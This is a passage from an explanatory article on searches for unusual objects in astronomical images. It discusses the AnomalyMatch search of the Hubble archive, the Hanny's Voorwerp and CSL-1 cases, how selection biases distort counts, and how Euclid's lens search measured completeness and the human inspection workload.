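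| Obtain a redshift | A chance alignment, or a nearby object that only looks distant | Half an hour to many hours of telescope time |
| Compare models | Explanations that cannot reproduce the shape, brightness and motion together | Weeks or months of a specialist's work |

If the telescope shifts by 2 arcseconds between exposures, a real object moves 40 pixels across the detector, while a detector fault stays on the same pixels. In the Galaxy Zoo forum thread *odd object in the centre of image*, a user asked about a nearly square object in a Hubble picture. A project scientist thought it came from known bad spots on the detector of Hubble's Wide Field Camera 3. The telescope had apparently moved slightly between the exposures for two filters, so the bad spots covered slightly different patches of sky.

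A wider view can reveal a companion, a cluster or the rest of a long arc. In the picture of the Cetus object, light from something else enters the frame at the top right. The full Hubble image would show whether it comes from another galaxy that might have caused the distortion.

Hubble has already observed the Cetus object at 606 nanometres as well as 814, so anyone can compare the colour of its lobes with that of its core. Other telescopes may also reveal an unrelated source nearby. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checks for such sources near stars whose unexplained infrared light some astronomers had proposed as a possible sign of Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that collect a star's energy. For one candidate, the infrared light in one band is centred about 2.6 arcseconds from the star. Images from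 another survey show a faint, probably distant source about 5 arcseconds to the north-east, which may contribute some of that light.

Measuring a redshift is usually the first step that requires new observations. Keel, Chojnowski and colleagues (2011) took spectra with 2.1-metre and 3-metre telescopes for *The Galaxy Zoo survey for giant AGN-ionized clouds* (AGN stands for "active galactic nucleus"). They needed 30 minutes for a first look and up to two hours for faint lines. Their targets were nearby galaxies, and many Hubble objects are much fainter. Against the glow of the night sky, an object ten times fainter takes about 100 times as long, so 30 minutes becomes 50 hours on a 3-metre telescope. An 8-metre telescope collects seven times as much light and would need about seven hours.

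Several models may reproduce the same image, so the most useful ones also make predictions that differ. For example, models of stripping and models of mergers predict different motions for a galaxy's stars.

### Hanny's Voorwerp

The best-known success of this kind came from a volunteer. According to *K-DRIFT Science Theme* (2026), the Dutch schoolteacher Hanny van Arkel was classifying pictures for Galaxy Zoo in 2007 when she noticed an irregular cloud beside the spiral galaxy IC 2497. The cloud became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object".

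*Galaxy Zoo: 'Hanny's Voorwerp', a quasar light echo?* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2009) describes the first investigation. The first clue was that the cloud was about 19 times as bright through the survey's green filter as through its red one. Deeper images from another telescope showed that it was real and larger than it had seemed, about 18 by 40 arcseconds, with a nearly round hole some 16,000 light years wide.

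A 4.2-metre telescope took a spectrum of the cloud in a 30-minute exposure in January 2008, and a second telescope observed it in February. The cloud's velocity differed from the galaxy's by only 269 kilometres per second, so the two were probably near each other. Most of the green light came from oxygen atoms that had lost two electrons. The spectrum also showed neon atoms that had lost four electrons, which requires more energetic radiation than ordinary stars produce.

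Fast shocks can also strip atoms of electrons, but they would have to travel at about 400 kilometres per second, and velocities within the cloud varied by only about 90. The gas was also too cool, at about 13,500 kelvin, whereas shock models predict around 20,000 or more. Radiation from an active nucleus fitted the observations better, but the gas became more highly ionised farther from IC 2497, which complicated that explanation.

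Lintott's team then calculated how powerful the nucleus had to be. In a steady state, electrons recombine with hydrogen ions as often as radiation strips them from hydrogen atoms, and about one recombination in 12 produces light at 486.1 nanometres. The brightness of that line therefore gives the number of energetic photons the cloud absorbs. Seen from the nucleus, the cloud spans about 38 degrees, so it intercepts only about 3% of the radiation sent out in all directions. The nucleus therefore had to be as powerful as a quasar, emitting at least 10⁴⁵ ergs per second in ionising radiation, or about 260 billion times the Sun's total output. The gas's low density and degree of ionisation set an upper limit about three times higher.

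But IC 2497 showed no quasar. The Swift satellite recorded fewer than three X-ray photons from the galaxy in about an hour. Even a quasar behind very dense gas should have produced about 130, because some of its X-rays would have reflected off surrounding material. The team also argued that dust hiding a quasar would glow more strongly in the infrared than IC 2497 does. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the paper gives two values for the galaxy's infrared output. The higher one, which fits the listed measurements, is more than half the minimum power required.

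The team preferred the explanation that the quasar had faded. Light that travels from the nucleus to the cloud and then to us arrives later than light that comes directly, so the cloud shows us the nucleus as it was earlier. The delay is:

delay = (*s* / *c*) · tan(*φ* / 2)

Here *s* is the separation on the sky, *c* is the speed of light, and *φ* is the angle at the nucleus between the direction to us and the direction to the cloud. For a separation of 65,000 light years, the delay is 65,000 years if the cloud lies directly to one side (*φ* = 90°), about 38,000 years if it is on our side of the galaxy at 60°, and about 113,000 years if it is on the far side at 120°. *The Sudden Death of the Nearest Quasar* (2010) gives a likely range of 45,000 to 70,000 years.

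Radio observations supported a rival explanation, that the nucleus might still be powerful but dense gas blocks its light towards us and not towards the cloud. *Revealing Hanny's Voorwerp* (2009) reports that the cloud is part of a much larger complex of hydrogen, perhaps left over from an encounter with a nearby group of galaxies. *Hanny's Voorwerp* (2011) describes a weak radio jet that points from the nucleus towards the cloud.

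Better X-ray spectra favoured the explanation that the quasar had faded. According to Keel and colleagues, they showed only modest absorption and an ionising output of about 10⁴² ergs per second, at least a thousand times too low to account for the cloud's ionisation. Later Hubble images did not overturn this explanation. *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (2012) identifies small patches of recent star formation in the cloud and an expanding ring of gas near the nucleus.

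AnomalyMatch could easily have missed this object. At the cloud's redshift of 0.05, its bright oxygen and hydrogen lines fall outside the F814W filter, and the cloud is several times longer than a cutout. The filter would capture the main oxygen line of a similar cloud only at redshifts of about 0.42 to 0.92.

### From one cloud to a class

Astronomers could not tell from one cloud whether quasars often fade this quickly, so Keel and colleagues looked for more. A group of 199 Galaxy Zoo volunteers examined 18,116 galaxies with known or possible active nuclei over six weeks in 2009. Other volunteers posted finds on the project's forum, since a nucleus that had faded might no longer be catalogued as active. The team removed false clouds caused by slight misalignment between images taken through different filters, then took spectra of the best candidates.

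Researchers confirmed 19 galaxies in which an active nucleus lights gas clouds more than 33,000 light years from the centre. In seven, the clouds seemed to receive more radiation than the nucleus now emits. At least 14 of the 19 were interacting or merging, which suggests that tidal tails often supply the gas. The team estimated that the nuclei's bright phases last 20,000 to 200,000 years.

*Archaeology of Galactic Nuclei Activity* (2026) lists three more cases from a later search around 111 nearby active nuclei. Casey, Hickox and colleagues (2026) report the largest new sample in *AGN Archaeology*. They used spectra taken at many points across each of about 10,000 galaxies to look for stronger signs of an active nucleus in the outskirts than at the centre. An automated selection gave 131 candidates, but further checks left only 34. In several of the rejected galaxies, the nucleus was still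 active or a second active nucleus lay off-centre.

The signs of past activity in the 34 galaxies are on average 11,000 light years from the galaxies' centers. The team used this distance and the number of cases to estimate that an active phase typically lasts more than 130,000 years. However, some of the galaxies may only appear to be fading, because most are edge-on and the team's model shows that a galaxy's tilt affects how its spectrum is classified.

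"Voorwerp" has since become a general term for such clouds, according to *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025).

### A cosmic string that was a pair of galaxies

CSL-1 looked even more exotic but turned out to be ordinary. Ground-based images showed what looked like two almost identical elliptical galaxies 1.9 arcseconds apart, both at a redshift of about 0.46. They could have been two similar galaxies or two images of one galaxy behind a gravitational lens, but no lens was visible and neither image was distorted. The discovery paper, *CSL-1*, argued that if a lens was responsible, it could only be a cosmic string.

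A cosmic string is a hypothetical thread of concentrated energy left over from the early universe. A straight one would create duplicate images of the galaxies behind it without stretching them. Finding one would have been evidence of new physics.

The first redshifts had an error of 0.008, or about 1,600 kilometres per second, too large to show how closely the galaxies' speeds matched. *Further spectroscopic observations of the CSL-1 object* describes better spectra from the Very Large Telescope in Chile. The two galaxies still looked very much alike, so the spectra did not rule out a string. But unlike the ordinary explanation, the string explanation predicted that the faint outer parts of the images would end in sharp edges.

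Hubble tested this on 12 January 2006 over six orbits, with the same camera and filter as in the AnomalyMatch search. *Gravitational lensing by cosmic strings* reports no sharp edges. The outer parts of the two galaxies had different shapes, with warped features that were probably tidal tails. *The true nature of CSL-1* concludes that the object is a pair of interacting giant elliptical galaxies.

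A separate team led by Eric Agol obtained Hubble images of CSL-1 the following month. In *Hubble Imaging Excludes Cosmic String Lens*, the team showed that the two galaxies are elongated in different directions, which no lens model could explain. CSL-1 would belong with the mergers in the AnomalyMatch catalogue.

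## What the sample can measure and how it compares with other searches

The AnomalyMatch catalogue is most useful to astronomers who need individual objects. A single object can be enough to settle a question, as CSL-1 was. Someone planning to observe lenses can look through the pictures of the 86 unreferenced candidates, choose the few with a clear counter-image and request spectra of those. How many objects the search missed doesn't matter for this purpose, or for choosing a few ring galaxies to compare with a simulation.

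The catalogue can also help to train other search programs, but a network trained on it will tend to pick out the same kinds of object as AnomalyMatch. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, describe a similar problem in a search of Euclid's images for lenses. They retrained their networks on lenses that earlier versions had helped to find, 701 of them near-certain and 544 probable. To keep the networks from finding only a few familiar kinds of lens, they added simulated lenses to the training set and had volunteers inspect random images, which could reveal kinds that the networks missed. Similar precautions would help anyone training on the Hubble catalogue, as would having a second person check the labels first.

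### Why the counts are not frequencies

The catalogue has 18 times as many mergers as jellyfish galaxies, but mergers may not be 18 times as common. An example shows how misleading such a ratio can be. Suppose the sky has two objects of type A and two of type B per square degree, and Hubble's images cover 30 square degrees. Type A is a popular target, so astronomers have also pointed Hubble at 140 known examples. The training set contains many objects of type A and nothing like type B.

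| Stage | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| In the images by chance | 60 | 60 |
| Observed on purpose | 140 | 0 |
| Total in the archive | 200 | 60 |
| Share that ranks in the top 5,000 | 60% | 10% |
| Number that the classifier sees | 120 | 6 |
| Share that the classifier labels correctly | 90% | 50% |
| Number in the catalogue | 108 | 3 |

Type A now seems 36 times as common as type B. Targeting contributes a factor of 3.3, the network 6 and the classifier 1.8. A user would need all of these numbers to recover the true ratio, but O'Ryan and Gómez measured none of them for any type.

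The real search had the same kinds of bias. Mergers and lenses made up 64% of the anomalies in the training set, and Hubble observed many clusters because they were already known for their arcs. With a limit of 5,000 cutouts, each high-scoring merger also left less room for other objects. O'Ryan and Gómez say that in future searches they would use the labelling step to filter out mergers. That would leave more room for rarer types, but it would also completely change the counts, even for the same sky.

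Confirmed objects can still set a lower limit on the number in the archive. If spectra confirmed 50 of the candidate lenses, the archive would contain at least 50 lenses, regardless of how the search chose them.

### Whether the search was the first

O'Ryan and Gómez call their work the "first comprehensive systematic anomaly search" of the Hubble Legacy Archive. Two earlier projects had already searched much of the archive, each for a single type of object. Garvin's volunteers found 252 lens candidates that Hubble had photographed by chance, and O'Ryan's 2023 search found 21,926 interacting systems. Mergers, lenses and arcs make up 69% of the 1,176 anomalies, so most of the catalogue consists of types that other searches had already looked for.

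No earlier search seems to have looked for so many types of object at once in so many Hubble images, although the images all came from one camera and one filter. The newest part of the result is the lists of rarer objects, which include the 18 unreferenced jellyfish galaxies and the 43 objects that O'Ryan could not classify. Two people did the search with a single graphics processor and 1,400 labelled images.

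### Volunteers, outliers and similar images

Galaxy Zoo: Weird and Wonderful asked volunteers to look for unusual galaxies. According to O'Ryan and Gómez, it formally separated interesting oddities from uninteresting ones. The distinction is useful because satellite trails, for example, look odd but are rarely worth studying. Gómez and colleagues cite the project as evidence that instructions need special care, because volunteers and specialists can mean different things by "odd". When several people look at each image, their disagreement also shows which cases are doubtful, but O'Ryan's labels can't show this because he assigned them alone.

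Astronomaly, the program that Gómez's team used for comparison, can start without labels by finding outliers with an "isolation forest", which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random measured feature. An ordinary galaxy resembles many others, so it might take 20 splits to separate it from all of them, while an unusual one might be alone after four. The user's ratings steer the search only after this step. AnomalyMatch needs at least one example at the start, but it searches for the user's chosen kind of object from the first round.

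Protégé, Astronomaly's successor, uses features from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels. Roughly speaking, the network learns to produce similar lists of numbers for two altered copies of the same galaxy image. Galaxies that look alike then have similar lists, so Protégé can recommend images similar to the ones a user liked. Gómez and colleagues say this works efficiently on datasets of up to millions of galaxies.

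*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) reports a search of Euclid images that combined Protégé with PineForest, a type of isolation forest that takes a user's labels into account. One member of the team labelled 10,000 images. PineForest used these labels to select from new images, and the team inspected another 8,200. The search produced 799 candidate anomalies in eight categories. The same team member created the categories while looking through the candidates, so they depend on one person's judgement, much like O'Ryan's classes.

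In 2022, George Stein's team used self-supervised learning to search 76 million galaxy images from ground-based telescopes only for lenses. The team could start with a single known lens and use the program to find the images with descriptions most similar to that lens's. The team then trained a simple classifier on the descriptions, checked its best candidates by eye and reported 1,192 new lens candidates.

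### Euclid's lens search

Euclid's lens team began with a trial on the telescope's first small release, a week of observations covering 63 square degrees. The trial, which the team made public in 2025, found about 600 candidate lenses (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*). According to a 2015 forecast, Euclid will photograph about 170,000 lenses in its full survey of 14,000 square degrees.

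The team's new catalogue, dated 24 November 2026, covers about 2,000 square degrees. The researchers removed stars, overexposed objects and faint galaxies from about 900 million detected sources, and five neural networks scored the remaining 68 million. Nearly 7,000 volunteers inspected about 300,000 of these, and specialists graded some 30,000. The search produced 6,073 grade A lenses ("sure") and 8,999 grade B lenses ("probable"), more high-confidence candidates than all previous catalogues combined. In 84 of the candidates, one galaxy appears to lens two sources at different distances. Astronomers had previously known of only about ten such systems.

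The team also measured how much it had missed:

completeness = found / (found + missed)

To estimate the number missed, Lines and colleagues had volunteers inspect 50,000 of the 68 million images at random, whatever their scores. These contained five grade A and 16 grade B lenses. Scaled up, that implies about 6,800 grade A lenses and 28,600 of either grade, so the catalogue would contain 89% of the first group and 53% of the two grades together. But the volunteers had probably overlooked some lenses among the random images as well. After correcting for this, the team estimated the completeness at 81% for grade A and 43% for both grades together. Five lenses are a small sample, so the first figure could reasonably be anywhere from 64% to 90%. (Holloway and colleagues give 73% and 34% for the main part of the search alone.)

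These estimates assume the specialists' grades are correct, so they leave out any lens the specialists would not recognise. To test the human part of the search, the team added simulated lenses to the images. When the lensed light was less than about ten times as strong as the background noise, volunteers and specialists together usually recovered fewer than one in five of the simulated lenses.

In a third test, the search recovered 290 (96%) of the 303 previously published lenses that specialists considered certain from Euclid's images. Lines and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because earlier searches, mostly from the ground, had favoured bright, wide lenses.

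O'Ryan and Gómez could run similar tests on the Hubble images with little extra work, because their network has already scored every cutout. They could look up where Garvin's lens candidates rank. As with Euclid, the result would probably make the network look better than it is.

A random sample would work for mergers. The 21,926 interacting systems from 2023 had about 3.6 entries each, so roughly one cutout in 1,260 shows one of them. A random 50,000 cutouts should contain about 40 that show a known interacting system, and one person could look through all 50,000 in 14 hours at one a second. The same sample would contain few lenses, if any, so inserting simulated lenses would be better.

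Even a grade A does not confirm that a candidate is a lens. Astronomers took new spectra of 12 of the Euclid candidates, and in one grade A system the arc seemed to have the same redshift as the supposed lens, though light from the supposed lens may have contaminated the measurement. A spectroscopic programme due to start in late 2026 aims to measure the redshifts of both lens and source in 10,000 systems, which would show how often candidates of each grade are real lenses.

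### Why the yields are not comparable

The table divides the number of lens candidates from three searches by the number of images each one covered.

| Search | Images | Lens candidates | Candidates per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Ryan and Gómez, Hubble | 99.6 million | 140 | 1.4 |
| Stein's team, ground-based | 76 million | 1,192 | 16 |
| Lines and colleagues, Euclid | 68 million | 15,072 | 222 |

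The Euclid search found about 160 times as many candidates per image as the Hubble search, but much of the difference comes from what each team counted as an image. The Hubble cutouts include star fields and repeated views of the same galaxy, whereas the Euclid team removed more than nine-tenths of its sources before running its networks. Dividing Euclid's 15,072 candidates by the original 900 million sources gives 17 per million, almost the same rate as for Stein's team.

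The searches also counted candidates differently. Stein's team counted only new ones, O'Ryan and Gómez included 54 that already had references, and the Euclid total leaves out 9,010 "possible" lenses. O'Ryan sorted 1,339 objects alone, while 67 specialists worked on the Euclid candidates, with about ten looking at each. The Hubble search's list had limited places, and mergers filled some that might otherwise have gone to lenses.

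Image sharpness also affects which lenses a search can find. Lines and colleagues cite a prediction that the ring around a lens galaxy has an average radius of only 0.4 arcseconds. Hubble and Euclid can resolve many rings of this size, but ground-based telescopes blur a large share of them into the galaxy's light.

To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to run them on the same images with the same number of labels and the same limit on inspection. The Galaxy Zoo test came closest to this, and AnomalyMatch and Astronomaly performed roughly equally in it.

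### The case for survey telescopes

O'Ryan and Gómez argue that AnomalyMatch will be most useful on survey telescopes, which photograph large areas of sky without choosing individual objects. They reason that if about 65% of the finds were undocumented even in Hubble's targeted observations, an unexplored survey should contain many more. The percentage is weak evidence because it depends heavily on what SIMBAD listed, but the conclusion is probably right. In the new Euclid catalogue, about 96% of the grade A and B lenses had not appeared in earlier publications.

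That catalogue also shows how quickly a specialised team can find the obvious examples. It is dated 12 days after the public release of the data, although the team had earlier access. AnomalyMatch may therefore be more useful for types of object that nobody is searching for systematically. Even the lens search found unexpected objects, including ring-like shapes with nothing visible at the centre in any filter.

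There has been little independent comment on the Hubble search. Scientific American quotes only Gómez. In the Astrobites article, Anavi Uppal, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, shares the researchers' enthusiasm for large surveys but points out that the labels are not definitive without follow-up observations.

The first large Euclid release came out on 12 November 2026 and covers about 14% of the planned survey (Leroy and Escoffier, 2026, *Télescope spatial Euclid*). *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) describes images, spectra and catalogues of about a billion objects. Measurements of how matter along the line of sight slightly distorts galaxy shapes will follow in June 2027, along with other cosmology products. A search for unusual shapes can start now because it needs only images and positions.

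Two other surveys were still forthcoming in late November 2026, according to Holloway and colleagues. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years, and NASA's Roman Space Telescope will take sharp infrared images of wide areas. The team expects Roman's wide survey to overlap Euclid's by 470 square degrees and Rubin's to overlap it by at least 7,000, so astronomers can use Euclid's lenses to train networks for both.

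Rubin may photograph 20 billion galaxies, but it observes from the ground, so its images will miss many small arcs and rings. Its main advantage is recording changes over time. Lines and colleagues suggest using Rubin to watch the Euclid lenses for supernovae in the galaxies behind them. Such supernovae would provide time delays, as lensed quasars do. AnomalyMatch works on still images, but Gómez and colleagues propose extending it to data that change with time.

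*High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam Using AnomalyMatch* (2026) applies AnomalyMatch to infrared images from JWST. For Euclid, Gómez and colleagues have added a tool that makes cutouts directly from the telescope's source catalogues, so users don't have to prepare the images first. As of early December 2026, no AnomalyMatch search of Euclid or Rubin images seems to have been published.

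### How much people would have to inspect

In a similar search of Euclid data, inspecting the results would be a bigger obstacle than computing time. At the speed of the Hubble search, one graphics processor would need about 38 days to process the 1.5 billion galaxies that Euclid should observe, and several processors could share the work.

Suppose AnomalyMatch listed all 170,000 lenses forecast for Euclid, and 12% of the list were ordinary objects, as in the Hubble search. The list would have 170,000 / 0.88, or about 193,000 entries, including about 23,000 ordinary objects. At ten seconds per entry, one person could inspect the list in about 540 hours, or 67 working days, and ten people could do it in less than two weeks.

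This is almost certainly too optimistic, partly because the 12% counts every type of anomaly as a success. Only 184 of the 1,339 Hubble objects were lenses, arcs or lensed quasars, so someone looking only for those would have to discard 86% of the list. At that rate, a list with 170,000 lenses would have more than 1.2 million entries. Labelling mergers as nominal during training should help, but nobody has measured by how much.

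The share of ordinary objects also rises further down the ranking, and O'Ryan and Gómez looked at only the very top. In the Euclid search, 74% of the images that the networks scored highest were grade A or B lenses, but those images included only about 21% of all such lenses. To find more, the team sent volunteers images from much further down the ranking, to the point where only about 8% were lenses.

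In a survey of 1.5 billion galaxies, the top 1% of scores would be 15 million images, about 88 times the number of lenses in the forecast. Most of those images therefore could not be lenses, although O'Ryan and Gómez wrote in their preprint that the top 1% should consist almost entirely of anomalies, provided the data contain them.

New images may also change the error rate. Euclid's pixels are twice as wide as those in the Hubble cutouts, and its detectors have different faults, so a user would have to retrain the network and measure its errors again.

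The Euclid team's experience gives a more realistic estimate of the work. Its survey will eventually cover seven times the area of the new catalogue. With the same method, volunteers would have to inspect about 2 million images and specialists about 210,000. At the current completeness, the search would still miss more than half of the grade A and B lenses. Better networks should reduce the work, but Lines and colleagues doubt that they can recruit many more specialists and expect that later searches will probably have to automate the final grading.
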